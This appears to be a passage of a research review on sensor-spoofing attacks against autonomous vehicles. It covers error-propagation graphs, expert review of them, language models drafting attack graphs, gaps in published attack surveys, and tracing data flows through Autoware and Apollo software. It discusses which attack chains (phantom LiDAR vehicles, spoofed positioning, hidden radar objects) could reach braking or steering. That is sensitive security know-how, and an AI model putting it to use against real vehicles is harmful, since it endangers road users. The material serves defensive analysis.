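| Changing effect | Whether the error itself changes over time, as when a phantom car moves | True or false |
| Distance to the vehicle | How near the effect is to the attacked vehicle | Close: needs an immediate response; medium: will matter soon; far: no direct influence |

Zhang and colleagues describe these values as mainly qualitative, since exact figures would depend on the surroundings and each vehicle's design. The first version of the study had a seventh attribute for how much an attack depends on particular road, light or weather conditions. The current version moves this into notes on the links.

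Coarse values can obscure large differences between attacks. One rule caps continuity at medium if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, so an attack that hides a car in 90% of frames and one that hides it in 98% can both rate as high. In a given 60-frame stretch, the weaker attack has only about a 0.2% chance ($0.90^{60}$) of making the 60-frame tracker from the first section delete the car, compared with about 30% for the stronger one.

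Distance has a similar problem, because "close" has no fixed value in metres. A vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second must brake immediately for a stationary object 40 metres ahead, but one moving at walking pace does not need to.

### Rules for drawing a graph

Two analysts could easily draw the same attack in different ways, so the current version contains 27 construction rules. Some define what counts as a node. The attack node must be the earliest point the attacker controls, such as a false satellite signal rather than the false position it produces. The analyst adds a new error node whenever a mistake enters a function where it means something different. For example, a box in the wrong place becomes a track in the wrong place and then a wrong forecast. Only physical results count as impacts, so a bad plan is still an error.

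Other rules restrict the links. The receiving function must use the wrong information, so there is usually no link from a missed object to a routing error. An error can reach localization only if it affects an estimate of the vehicle's position, orientation or motion, and planning only if it changes something the planner uses, such as the colour of a traffic light or the position of an obstacle. A link to braking or collision needs a close effect and a moving vehicle. If a later function would probably correct the mistake, the analyst leaves the link out or marks it "only if recovery fails".

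Attributes can also change along a chain. Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high, because a tracker retains an object between detections. Prediction can reduce distance from medium to close.

The tracking rule does not distinguish between attacks that create a phantom car and attacks that hide a real one. A tracker that bridges gaps will preserve a phantom car, but it will also preserve a real car that an attack hides in most frames. An analyst who applied the rule to a hidden car would conclude that the tracker helps the attack persist, when it actually works against the attack. The graphs of individual attacks avoid this mistake by requiring high continuity from the start when the aim is to hide something.

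The analyst represents sensor fusion as a link with a condition. Suppose a pedestrian is in front of a car that has a camera and LiDAR. If the software reports a pedestrian whenever either sensor detects one, both sensors must miss the pedestrian for the combined result to be wrong, so the analyst draws one link with two sources. If the software gives the LiDAR priority over the camera, a LiDAR miss alone may make the combined result wrong, so the analyst draws a link from the LiDAR miss alone and adds the note "LiDAR dominates fusion".

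However, that note is plain text, because the rules formalize only the six attributes and leave assumptions about fusion, maps, the attacker's knowledge and the strength of the evidence to written annotations. A program could check a graph for continuity or distance, but it could not determine whether LiDAR dominates in a particular car. Each precondition also covers only one source at a time, so it cannot compare two sensors' errors. More than half of the attack categories in the study's main table have a note about fusion or a single-sensor design. For those attacks, an engineer can use the graph to identify which fact about the vehicle to look up, but has to find the answer elsewhere.

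### A false vehicle, by two routes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a vehicle that exists only in the LiDAR data of a moving car. The car fuses LiDAR and camera data, and the impact they consider is hard braking.

The direct route goes from the false LiDAR detection to a false object after fusion, then to a planning error and to the brakes. The last link requires the phantom to appear close to the car, and according to the paper, this is where the attack usually fails. A real car a few metres away returns a dense, detailed set of points that is hard to imitate, and newer LiDAR sensors have countermeasures. If the phantom appears at medium distance instead, the precondition for hard braking is not met and the path ends there.

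A longer route runs through tracking and prediction. The table shows the published rules applied to a phantom that moves, appears at medium distance and persists, but not reliably, for several frames.

| Error | Continuity | Distance | Condition on the link into this error | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False vehicle in the LiDAR detections | Medium | Medium | The attack produces a false detection | – |
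| False vehicle after fusion | Medium | Medium | Fusion lets the LiDAR outweigh the camera | – |
| False track | High | Medium | At least medium continuity; a changing effect | Continuity rises |
| False predicted path | High | Close | High continuity; a changing effect | Distance falls |
| Planning error | High | Close | The predicted path conflicts with the car's own | – |

The final link, to hard braking, requires a close effect and a moving car, and both conditions now hold. The planner responds to the phantom's predicted path, which crosses the car's, even though the phantom has not come any nearer.

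The longer route avoids the distance condition but adds others. The phantom has to persist and move consistently, in a traffic situation where the two paths would meet. The fusion condition applies to both routes, so neither reaches the brakes if the camera can override the LiDAR.

It is unclear how plausible the longer route is. The paper's example describes it as the more plausible of the two and its requirements as achievable. But elsewhere the paper says that attacks through tracking and prediction need high precision as well as high continuity, and it leaves open whether such attacks are feasible. Its general rules include no precision requirement for these links, so someone who followed only the rules would rate the route as easier than the paper does.

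The conclusion about the direct route is also uncertain because it depends on speed. At low speed, "close" means within the few metres where a phantom is hardest to produce, but on a motorway it covers a much longer distance. The phantom obstacle in the action-flow study's example of path 4 made a car brake hard.

### Eight findings from 121 papers

The study covers 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. It considers cameras, LiDAR, radar, satellite positioning and IMUs, but leaves out microphones and ultrasonic sensors, so five of the 14 flow patterns in the action-flow model have no counterpart in it. It also includes some attacks in which every sensor reports accurately, such as another driver following an unusual path that causes the prediction function to make a wrong forecast. An action flow that starts from a false reading cannot represent such an attack.

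The main table sorts the attacks into 34 categories, although the text on the expert review gives the number as 38. The discrepancy doesn't affect any of the findings.

Three of the eight findings concern the precision, continuity and proximity of the errors an attacker can produce. Precision tends to suffer outside the laboratory because of weather, lighting and sensor noise, and because attackers rarely know exactly which sensors and algorithms a vehicle uses. Many of the surveyed papers assume full knowledge of the target software, and one method needs the victim's own LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Continuity matters because trackers and Kalman filters correct brief faults. In a cited experiment on trajectory prediction, sustaining an error over six frames was substantially harder than producing it in one. Proximity matters because a distant error does not require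 the car to brake or swerve at once. Errors close to the car are often the hardest to create, since a nearby object fills more of the camera image and returns more LiDAR points, leaving the attacker more real data to overcome.

Another three findings are about the vehicle and the road:

- Fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, yet researchers evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localization with fusion in place.
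- A chain of neural networks connected in a laboratory is not a full driving system. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, may make no prediction at all for an object that is hardly moving.
- Some errors affect the plan only indirectly, such as a misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong forecast. They lead to braking or a collision only in carefully chosen situations.

The last two findings describe how errors spread. Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error, as in the example of the false vehicle. Localization errors can reach object detection, prediction and planning, because all three depend on knowing where the vehicle is. This agrees with the tally of action flows, 32 of which begin at localization. The two results are only partly independent, since both models describe the same standard software structure.

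The rules and the findings are also partly circular. For example, one rule requires an error to be close before it can cause braking, which repeats the finding that proximity is critical for braking. The rules on continuity in tracking and amplification by prediction repeat findings in the same way. Because the rules and findings come from the same reading of the literature, applying the rules to the surveyed attacks cannot confirm the findings. Support for them has to come from the underlying experiments, which vary a good deal.

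Zhang and colleagues identify 12 under-explored types of attack from gaps in the graph, up from 11 in the first version. These attacks fall into three broad classes: new combinations of sensors and errors, errors that grow in later functions, and errors that exploit a dependency between functions. The researchers tried three of the 12 in small trials on recorded driving data.

The 12 entries here are not comparable with the 77 undemonstrated attack vectors in the action-flow study. Xu and colleagues counted each pairing of a spoofing technique with an effect, whereas four of the 12 entries are whole clusters of attacks. This difference in counting could account for most of the gap.

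### Fifteen experts review the graphs

To check their work, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study with 15 specialists in autonomous-vehicle security. Each received a short introduction and a finished graph of a paper they had written or knew well, then filled in a questionnaire. The reviews covered 13 attack categories, and 87% of the reviewers were confident or very confident in their answers.

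| Subject | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Graph correct or largely correct, on each of six dimensions | At least 90% |
| Propagation path represented sufficiently | 100% |
| Assumptions and constraints modelled adequately | 93% |
| Uncertainty modelled adequately | 53% |
| Findings good or very good on correctness, relevance and clarity | 93%, 87% and 80% |
| An expert could draw a graph of a familiar paper in under an hour | 73% |
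| Would adopt similar methods in their own work | 87% |

Each of the 15 reviewers accounts for nearly seven percentage points, so "at least 90%" means that no more than one reviewer objected on any dimension, and 53% means eight people. Even if the reviewers had been a random sample of experts, 14 favourable answers out of 15 would be compatible with a true approval rate of about 70% to 99%. They were volunteers who already knew the papers, which makes the results even harder to generalise.

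The questionnaire defined correctness as faithfulness to the original paper's claims and demonstrated results. A paper's own author is among the best judges of this. But if the paper exaggerates what its attack would do to a real car, a faithful graph will repeat the exaggeration, and the author may be very unlikely to object. The approval rates are therefore good evidence that the graphs summarise the papers accurately, but not that errors pass through vehicles as the graphs indicate.

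The reviewers also saw the finished graph before they judged it, and it is easier to agree with a graph than to produce the same one independently. With 15 reviewers for 13 categories, there was almost no overlap, so the study cannot show whether two experts would agree about the same attack. A more informative study would have several people graph the same paper separately and compare the results, to test whether the 27 rules are clear enough for other people to use.

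The low score for uncertainty is probably the most useful result. The previous section used $q_f$ for the probability that an error on a given flow reaches the motion controller. An error-propagation graph helps an analyst see when $q_f$ is zero because some condition fails. When every condition holds, the graph doesn't show whether $q_f$ is 1% or 90%. The paper says that the model is deliberately compact and qualitative, and that it should complement realistic experiments.

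Nobody timed the hour per graph; it is an estimate from a questionnaire. The options were "a few minutes", "approximately one hour" and two longer ones, so the 73% probably includes people who meant about an hour. Respondents were also estimating the time for a paper they already knew. An unfamiliar paper would have to be read first, which would add a lot of time to a survey of 121 papers.

### Graphs drafted by language models

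A language model could do most of this reading. Zhang and colleagues gave three models (OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text of attack papers, along with definitions of the nodes, attributes and links. They included examples of single nodes and links but no complete graph, so that the models couldn't imitate the human versions. Later they regenerated all the graphs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and judged the results themselves.

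Every draft contained a complete chain from attack to impact. The paper reports that 65–70% of the drafts had no structural errors, 25–30% had one or two, and at most 5% had more. But in its published table, which lists 35 papers, only 19 graphs (54%) have no structural errors. Another 15 have one or two, and one has several.

"Structural" errors also include only wrong or missing nodes and links, so a graph can count as error-free with a wrong attribute. The authors' comments correct a distance or a changing-effect value in three of the 19 error-free graphs. These mistakes matter because the attributes distinguish the error-propagation graph from an ordinary diagram of connected functions. In a fourth graph among the 19, the model's feasibility assessment left out important things that the attacker would need to know or have.

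In seven of the 16 structurally flawed graphs, the model added a fusion step or a mismatch between sensors that didn't belong there, in some cases where the original attack involved no camera at all. The authors suspect that in one case the model mixed in material from other papers. An invented fusion step matters because fusion often decides whether an attack works, but a reviewer who has read the paper describing the attack can easily catch the error.

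The models were less useful for checking human work. In 31 of the 35 cases, the machine's graph revealed no mistake in the human one. The paper recommends treating a machine graph as a first draft, recording which model produced it, and comparing two or three runs. It also warns that its results may change as models improve, and all the models it used date from 2025.

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets language models a harder task. Its attack graphs describe how an intruder moves through a car's internal computers and networks, starting from a connection such as Bluetooth, until they can affect steering or braking. The action-flow study excludes such intruders, so the graphs are not about sensor chains. *GARAGE* is still relevant because it tests whether a model can work out the steps of an attack without reading a description of it. For each of four well-documented hacks of production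 cars, the researchers removed the hack from a database of vulnerabilities and incident reports and hid the car's make and model. Eight language models then tried to reconstruct each attack from the vehicle's architecture, with ten attempts per model and car, for a total of 320 runs.

The main score measured whether the steps formed a workable sequence, and one broken step cancelled every step after it. Proprietary models averaged 59.0 out of 100, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 39.2. The published components of the score add up to only 90, so the scale is slightly harsher than it looks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the competing models, did the scoring and also came first. When two other models rescored half of the runs, the scores correlated fairly strongly, at 0.74 to 0.84.

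In 76.9% of the runs, the graph contained at least one invented element, such as a vulnerability or a protocol that does not exist. The share ranged from 52.5% to 95% depending on the model. These figures look much worse than those for error-propagation graphs, but the tasks and standards differ. A model given the paper mainly has to summarise it, while the models in the GARAGE experiment had to infer. One study counted structural errors, and the other counted any unsupported detail.

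Most of the failures were in the middle of the graphs. The way into the car was at least partly right in 95% of them and the effect on the vehicle in 98.8%, but the figure for the execution step in between, which depends on the particular car's software, was 15%. An error-propagation graph consists largely of intermediate steps, and its most important conditions also depend on the particular vehicle. If the result carries over, a model without a detailed description of the vehicle's design would do worst at the part that this kind of graph adds.

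Access to the database made no measurable difference. The average score over all models was 46.6 with it and 47.8 without, a gap well within the margin of error. Pi and colleagues still argue for keeping the database, because it lets an auditor trace a step to its source. They also take the overall results as evidence that models can transfer knowledge from attacks on other cars, but the similar scores with and without the database weaken that reading. The four hacks are among the best documented in the field, so the models' training data may well include them, and a model might still recognise a car from its architecture after its name is removed.

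Pi and colleagues would use models to propose candidate attack paths and leave human experts to judge their feasibility. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) automates more of the work. TARA stands for threat analysis and risk assessment, the procedure in the carmakers' standard. In the paper's system, one language-model agent builds pieces of an attack tree, another joins them and removes steps that break the user's constraints, and a third rates the feasibility of each step.

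## What counts of published attacks show about untested chains

Xu and colleagues found no demonstration for 77 of their 103 attack vectors, and Zhang and colleagues list 12 under-explored types of attack. Both counts depend on which papers the researchers found, which they kept and how they sorted them. Three other surveys cover much of the same literature under different rules, and comparing all five helps separate real gaps in the research from gaps created by a survey's method. The newest, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), was published in April.

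### Five surveys, five sets of rules

| Survey | Period covered | Papers kept | What a paper had to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 53 | An attack on a driving system's AI components that could plausibly work outside the computer, or a defence against one |
| Xu and colleagues | Not stated | 48 | A spoofing attack that leads to a wrong action by the vehicle |
| *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* | 2017–January 2024 | 21 | An attack on a deep-learning component that makes the whole vehicle fail |
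| Zhang and colleagues | 2015–2025 | 121 | A sensor attack or countermeasure for a car, ground robot or drone with modular software |
| Khan and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 48 | An attack on a road car's perception, or a relevant defence |

The searches differ as much as the rules. Shen and colleagues went through the complete paper lists of leading security, computer-vision, machine-learning and robotics venues, then added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues searched two databases for a similar but longer list of venues. Khan and colleagues searched by keyword, followed citations in both directions, and cut 124 candidates to 48. Xu and colleagues don't describe a search, so their empty cells are the hardest to interpret.

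The taxonomy has the best-documented search. It addresses four questions: which features the attacks share, which components they target, what the attacker must know and be able to do, and how a wrong output makes the vehicle fail. The search query returned 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference left 1,125, screening by title left 83, and screening by abstract left 30. Following citations raised the number to 50, and reading those in full left 21.

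Of the 21 papers, 18 present attacks on cars and three present attacks on drones. The attacks target perception in 13 papers, an end-to-end model in seven, and prediction and planning in one. None target localization or control.

The taxonomy counts no attacks on localization, which is surprising because 32 of the 44 action flows begin there. In 2020, Shen and other co-authors published an attack in which false satellite positions take over a car's fused position estimate and steer it off the road. Xu and colleagues' grid and Zhang and colleagues' catalogue list it as an attack on localization, while Khan and colleagues count it as an attack on sensor fusion. The taxonomy omits it, probably because the target is a Kalman filter and the taxonomy accepts only attacks on deep learning. The taxonomy suggests that localization is hard to simulate faithfully, which may be true, but the restriction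 to deep learning could produce the zero on its own.

Similarly, the taxonomy contains no attack on a ship because it excludes the two papers found on the subject. Their experiments used recorded data and never ran the vehicle's software. The gap reflects the lack of a demonstrated failure in an autonomous ship, even though researchers have studied attacks on ships.

Sorting the papers also introduces errors. At least two people read each paper in the taxonomy and filled in its row of a shared spreadsheet. Out of 228 cells, they disagreed about the category in roughly 20 and about its exact wording in roughly 80. They settled these disagreements in weekly meetings. Most of the early disagreements were about what the attacker knows, because papers often don't state it. Xu and colleagues report no comparable check on their grid.

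Khan and colleagues sorted their 48 papers into 20 attack methods. They count two methods as different if they differ in medium (such as a marking, an object or a signal), target module or physical principle, and one paper can contribute to several methods. Their diagram has four columns, for the sensor, the perception module, the class of attack and the attacker's objective. Bands run across the columns to show each route, and a band is thicker when more papers document its route.

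In the diagram by Khan and colleagues, the thick bands start at the camera and LiDAR. Radar has thin ones, and some routes are missing altogether. They call these missing routes "negative space" and recommend them to researchers as opportunities. The diagram is a useful record of where people have worked, but it also reflects its scope. Khan and colleagues class localization as part of planning, and their search terms mainly cover perception, so routes that begin with a false position were always likely to look thin.

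### How much of the vehicle researchers tested

In 2022, Shen and colleagues published the best-known figures on testing. Their table has 63 entries for the 53 papers surveyed, since some papers appear more than once. Of these entries, 57 (90.5%) include a test of a single component and 16 (25.4%) include a test of the whole system in some form. Ten entries have both kinds of test, 47 have only a component-level test and six have only a system-level test.

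For attacks on camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, the system-level share was 7.4%. Shen and colleagues compared this with shares of 100% and 94% in earlier surveys of attacks on drones and speech recognition, respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to car researchers, because a drone is much cheaper to crash than a car and a speech recogniser can be tested at a desk, but it does show that testing whole systems was normal in neighbouring fields.

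These figures cover work published up to 2021, and none of the later surveys repeats the count. Khan and colleagues report that 15 of the 48 papers they surveyed include real-world testing, but a real-world test can still cover only one component. For example, a researcher can photograph an altered road sign outdoors in the rain and run only a sign detector on the pictures.

One of the gaps from 2022 has narrowed. Shen and colleagues found no attack aimed at prediction or planning. They thought this understandable, because an attacker outside the car can usually reach those functions only by misleading perception or localization first. They also suggested that an attacker could avoid that step by moving a real vehicle in a way that misleads prediction while every sensor reading is correct. Zhang and colleagues now list three papers on attacks of that kind, two more in which a LiDAR detection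 error reaches prediction, and one on planning.

Fusion is harder to assess because the surveys seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that 4 of 59 attacks (about 7%) were tested under fusion. Khan and colleagues found that 7 of 48 papers (about 15%) were on attacks against fused systems, and in three of those seven the attacker manipulates only one sensor. The attacks in the taxonomy divide fairly evenly between vehicles that fuse different kinds of sensor and vehicles that don't.

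Most of the difference probably comes from selection. The taxonomy covers only papers that ran a driving system and made it fail. Many of those papers used Baidu's Apollo or another ready-made system, and such systems often include fusion whether or not the researcher is interested in it. Zhang and colleagues accept attacks on single components, in which the researcher typically downloads one detection model and attacks it. If selection is the reason, the surveys agree more than their percentages suggest. Most researchers have not tested a whole vehicle, but those who have often faced fusion.

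Reading 4 in 59 as a success rate would be a mistake. Nobody had tried the other 55 attacks against fusion, so the figure doesn't show whether fusion would stop them. Khan and colleagues describe the reverse mistake. In 16 of their 48 papers, the researchers recommend fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would withstand the attack they have just demonstrated.

Khan and colleagues tried one coordinated attack on a fused system by editing recorded camera and LiDAR data to imitate the readings of deceived sensors. This tests only the fusion software. They acknowledge that it leaves open whether anyone could produce those readings on a road, although their introduction calls the threat "practical".

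### How the 2022 gaps have aged

Later researchers have filled some of the empty cells in the action-flow grid, as we would expect if those cells mark real opportunities for an attacker. But at least one cell was wrongly marked empty from the start. In 2021, Yang and colleagues published a LiDAR attack that makes a car stop or change lanes for a vehicle that isn't there. Shen and colleagues include the paper in their survey, and it counts as a system-level attack under the taxonomy. Xu and colleagues cite that survey but list the attack's combination of effect and technique among their 77 undemonstrated vectors.

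A second case, a 2021 attack by Wang and colleagues, is less clear. Shen and colleagues list it as reaching camera-based localization, but Xu and colleagues appear to cite the same paper only as an attack on object detection.

Four chains that were empty in the grid have since gained published attacks:

- **LiDAR to trajectory prediction.** Lou and colleagues (2024) gave what Zhang and colleagues call the first physical-world demonstration. Errors in detecting a parked car led to a false forecast of its movement, with hard braking as the result.
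- **LiDAR to localization.** Zhang and colleagues list five papers, in three categories, that mislead a vehicle's estimate of its own position or motion. Nagata and colleagues published an attack on this chain in 2025.
- **Camera to SLAM.** Chen and colleagues (2024) caused large errors in mapping and in the estimated position. Khan and colleagues' table shows a test on recorded driving data, with no simulator and no outdoor conditions.
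- **Radar to a missed object.** Hunt and colleagues (2024) made real vehicles disappear from radar data. The same table shows simulations and physical trials.

Not all of these reach the brakes or the steering. Chen and colleagues show an effect only as far as localization, so their result fills a cell only if component-level tests count. For the radar chain, Zhang and colleagues attach the condition "Radar-only", meaning the car must have no camera or LiDAR that could still detect the vehicle ahead. They also describe published removals of this type as a form of jamming, which Xu and colleagues exclude. A separate attack in their catalogue hides objects from radar by physical means, so the cell is probably filled even if jamming is excluded.

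Even the result from Lou and colleagues is limited, because Apollo may make no prediction for a parked car, as the previous section described. In that case, the chain would break before the forecast.

There is a reasonable case that the model predicted these results. Xu and colleagues expected attacks on other sensors to corrupt localization just as attacks on satellite positioning do, and researchers have since misled localization through both LiDAR and the camera. A list of past attacks would not have supported that expectation. An engineer who acted on the expectation in 2022 would have been right to worry about more than the satellite receiver.

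On the other hand, it is difficult to publish a new attack that falls outside a grid this wide. With each sensor and effect counted once, 36 of the 57 pairs were empty in 2022, so a researcher who had never heard of the model and picked a pair at random would have chosen an empty one 63% of the time. In practice, researchers avoid the filled pairs because conferences reward novelty, so nearly every new attack within the model's scope will count as a success for the model.

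The number of vectors a successful attack fills also depends on the scoring rule. The grid has 27 vectors from LiDAR into localization, one for each combination of nine effects and three techniques, and all 27 were empty. On a strict count, a single paper that gets a LiDAR error into localization fills one of them. It fills nine if a false position automatically counts for all the later functions, and all 27 if the techniques are also interchangeable, as Xu and colleagues assume.

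A better test of the model would use its feasibility classes, the part that could have been wrong. If the classes were informative, the easier vectors should have been attacked successfully first. Of the four chains above, the radar chain was in a class that Xu and colleagues considered easy. LiDAR to prediction was in the hard class, which needed validation, as were most vectors from LiDAR to localization. Camera to SLAM could belong to either, depending on the mapping error. So two or three of the four were hard. Chance alone would give about two, because the hard class holds 36 of the 77 vectors. Four hand-picked cases can't show whether the ranking worked, but they give no sign that it did.

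Some later attacks fit no cell in the model's grid, which also counts against the model. Ma and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy includes, slow down a car's camera perception until the car crashes. The attack is within the model's scope because the false input enters through a camera, but the grid lists effects such as a missing or phantom object and has no entry for an object perceived late. The attacks that mislead prediction through another vehicle's driving have no cell either. Shen and colleagues had pointed to that gap in the same year without using a flow model.

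The grid has done fairly well at showing which functions a sensor error can enter, which depends mostly on how the software is connected. The later publications give little support to its feasibility ranking, and they can't show that the grid is complete. To test the grid properly, someone would have to set the cells and the scoring rule in advance, then record every serious attempt, including the failures.

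### Why a cell might be empty

The failures matter because a survey sees only what researchers publish. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks at the literature, that a given attack is feasible. Let $t$ be the probability that somebody has tried it, and $s$ the probability that a feasible attack succeeds and gets published once somebody tries. If the survey finds every paper and nobody publishes a success that didn't happen, then

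$$P(\text{feasible} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{p\,(1 - ts)}{1 - p\,ts}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50% and $s$ is 80%. If researchers have almost certainly tried the attack, with $t$ at 90%, an empty cell lowers the probability that it is feasible to about 22%. If they have probably not tried it, with $t$ at 10%, the probability falls only to 48%. These inputs are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. An empty cell is informative in well-studied parts of the grid but provides almost no evidence in neglected ones. Most of the empty cells are in localization, which accounted for very little of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed, while camera perception accounted for about 60%.

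Many cells are probably empty because nobody has tried those attacks. Khan and colleagues give several practical reasons for this in fused systems. The researcher has to deceive two or more sensors at once, which takes expensive equipment and a mix of skills in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering that few groups have. Existing simulators also model traffic much better than they model sensor attacks. These obstacles would not stop a well-funded attacker.

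For other cells, attacks may have been tried and failed without being published. Failed attacks are hard to publish, partly because a failure is hard to interpret. Most of the attacks that Kim and colleagues at first failed to reproduce worked in the end, but a less patient team might have given up without reporting the failures. Missing code makes failures even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues found that only 1 of 12 papers on sensor attacks had released any code, so when an attack fails, a team often can't tell whether the attack is infeasible or its own set-up is wrong.

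Some attacks may also have succeeded in private. Carmakers test their own vehicles, and a company that finds and fixes a weakness has little reason to publish it. Khan and colleagues note that the fusion software in commercial vehicles is largely closed to academics, so the people best placed to fill those cells are the least likely to publish. The literature offers no way to estimate how often this happens.

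Finally, a chain may have no published attacks because it doesn't exist in real vehicles. Four of the nine vectors that start from satellite positioning had no published attacks in 2022. Three of the four concern mapping or keeping the vehicle stable, and Xu and colleagues say that satellite positioning is rarely the main sensor for either job. They still class these vectors as easy to prove and count them among the 77.

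The two missing routes that Khan and colleagues single out as blind spots in the literature are even more doubtful. They found hardly any work on the route from radar to lane detection, and none on the route from satellite positioning to the labelling of camera or LiDAR data. But neither route corresponds to any of the 44 action flows, because that model places lane-finding and labelling in segmentation, which receives data only from the camera. Painted lines also reflect very little radar, so a car would have trouble using radar to stay in its lane even without an attacker.

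## Whether the chains exist in real driving software

Xu and colleagues based their list of functions partly on Baidu's Apollo, so a rough match between their flows and Apollo is expected. A harder test is to start from the code of a complete driving system and see which chains appear, which researchers can do only with open software. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, list Waymo, Aurora, Tesla and Mobileye among the developers whose code is closed to such analysis. They consider the most complete open systems to be Apollo and Autoware, which the non-profit Autoware Foundation maintains.

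### How the functions exchange messages

Autoware runs on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. Its programs, called nodes, each have a specific task. A node publishes its output as messages on a named topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. In the motorway example, the detector publishes the box around the car ahead on a topic, and the tracker subscribes to that topic. The detector's code does not have to mention the tracker.

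Apollo works in much the same way. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) explains that Apollo has its own middleware, Cyber RT. Cyber RT's topics are called channels. *Technical Report* (2022), a model-based threat analysis of Apollo, notes that several components can publish on one channel and several can subscribe to it.

An analyst can therefore draw an arrow from node $a$ to node $b$ whenever $a$ publishes on a topic to which $b$ subscribes:

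$$a \rightarrow b \quad \text{if} \quad \mathrm{Pub}(a) \cap \mathrm{Sub}(b) \neq \emptyset$$

The result is a computation graph, which *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) defines as the network of nodes and their communication interfaces. Any action flow that exists in the software should appear in this graph as a path from a sensor to the node that commands the vehicle.

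Parts of the hand-drawn model match Apollo's software. According to *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), Apollo's prediction module subscribes to localization, obstacle detection and traffic-light detection. The first two subscriptions fit patterns 5 and 2 of the action-flow model, respectively. The third has no obvious counterpart, because in the model traffic-light data goes straight from object detection to motion planning, so the list of flows seems slightly incomplete for Apollo.

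A path in the graph doesn't prove that an error can follow it. Suppose a node subscribes to topics A and B and publishes on topics C and D. The graph contains four routes through this node, but if its code uses A only to compute C and B only to compute D, no data flows from A to D or from B to C.

### Recovering a chain

An analyst can recover the graph by reading the code or by watching it run. The source files alone do not contain all the necessary information. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes a tool that collects publishers, subscriptions and timers from the source code, the build files and the launch files, which start and configure the nodes. Launch files can also rename topics. In an example from *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems* (Benchat, Briechle and colleagues, 2026), a node's source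 code uses the topic name "number", but the launch file changes it to "bit_number". Anyone who searched only the source code would connect the node to the wrong subscribers or to none.

Benchat and colleagues also measured how much of a system's structure software can recover. Their method combines fixed extraction rules with language models, and they compared its diagrams with reference diagrams by ROS 2 experts. On a 665-line test program, it recovered every element of the individual nodes, such as their message types. It did much worse on a part of Autoware with about 14,000 lines:

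| Diagrams of the Autoware code | Share of reported elements that were right | Share of the experts' elements that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Individual nodes | 78% | 55% |
| How the nodes fit together | 100% | 35% |

Autoware's developers often put the publishing commands in helper classes, where a tool that looks for the standard commands will miss them. The sample covers only three types of node and two launch files, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere in Autoware. Still, such a tool is much more likely to be right when it reports a connection than when it reports none. Empty cells in the literature pose a similar problem.

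Watching the software run avoids some of these difficulties. In *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems*, Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues (2022) follow individual messages from node to node. If a node publishes one message while it is still processing another, their method links the two automatically. But it can't do this when a node stores a message and uses it later.

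Driving software often stores data before using it. *Work-in-Progress* (2025), a study of scheduling in Autoware, describes some steps that run on a timer, so that the next step gets data at a steady rate, and others that wait for matching messages from several topics. Some data also pass through variables inside a node and never appear on a topic. For stored messages, Bédard and colleagues' method requires the developer to annotate the program with the inputs and outputs concerned.

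The method was tried on a reference system that copies Autoware's network of nodes but replaces the real computations with dummy work. One message from the front LiDAR led to three messages to the vehicle, between 370 and 571 milliseconds later, because nodes along the way stored and reused data. The timings mean little with dummy computations. The repetition is more interesting because the error-propagation graph gives an error that lasts one frame the lowest rating for continuity, but in a system built like this, one bad frame could affect several commands in a row.

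The method can also miss some data flows. ROS 2 nodes use a special topic to share how coordinate frames relate to each other. Each node stores these messages in a buffer and looks them up when needed, but the method traces them only as far as the buffer. In a driving system, the frames normally include the vehicle's position on the map, so a trace may omit some links from localization, where most action flows begin, to other functions.

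### A map of Autoware

Haque and colleagues mapped Autoware on a much larger scale in August 2026. They analysed 185 packages (folders of related code) containing 1,857 source files, and found 248 subscriptions, 500 publishers and 38 services, which let one node send a request to another and get a reply. They then used a heuristic to link inputs an attacker might influence to outputs that matter for safety, which gave 482 paths.

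The 482 paths are not comparable with the 44 action flows, because the example paths that Haque and colleagues give each cross a single package, from an input topic to an output topic, whereas an action flow runs from a sensor to the motion controller. The number of paths may also depend heavily on how many topics a package has. If the heuristic can pair any input with any output, a package with ten inputs and eight outputs could supply 80 paths.

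The individual links are more useful for checking the action-flow model. The table compares the model with Apollo's prediction subscriptions and the four examples from Autoware.

| Link in the code | Software | Counterpart in the action-flow model |
|---|---|---|
| Localization → prediction | Apollo | Pattern 5 |
| Obstacle detection → prediction | Apollo | Pattern 2, which puts tracking in between |
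| Traffic-light detection → prediction | Apollo | None obvious |
| Vehicle's estimated position and motion → mission planner → goal position | Autoware | Localization → path routing, in pattern 6 |
| Camera image → BEVFusion detector → objects | Autoware | Start of the camera flows in patterns 1 and 2 |
| Position estimate → localization filter → weighted candidate positions | Autoware | A step inside localization |
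| External emergency-stop signal → vehicle command gate → emergency command | Autoware | None, because it does not start from a sensor |

Seven links are far too few to measure how well the model fits overall, but those involving localization support the idea that a false position can reach several functions. *Technical Report* also finds that several of Apollo's components receive the vehicle's position.

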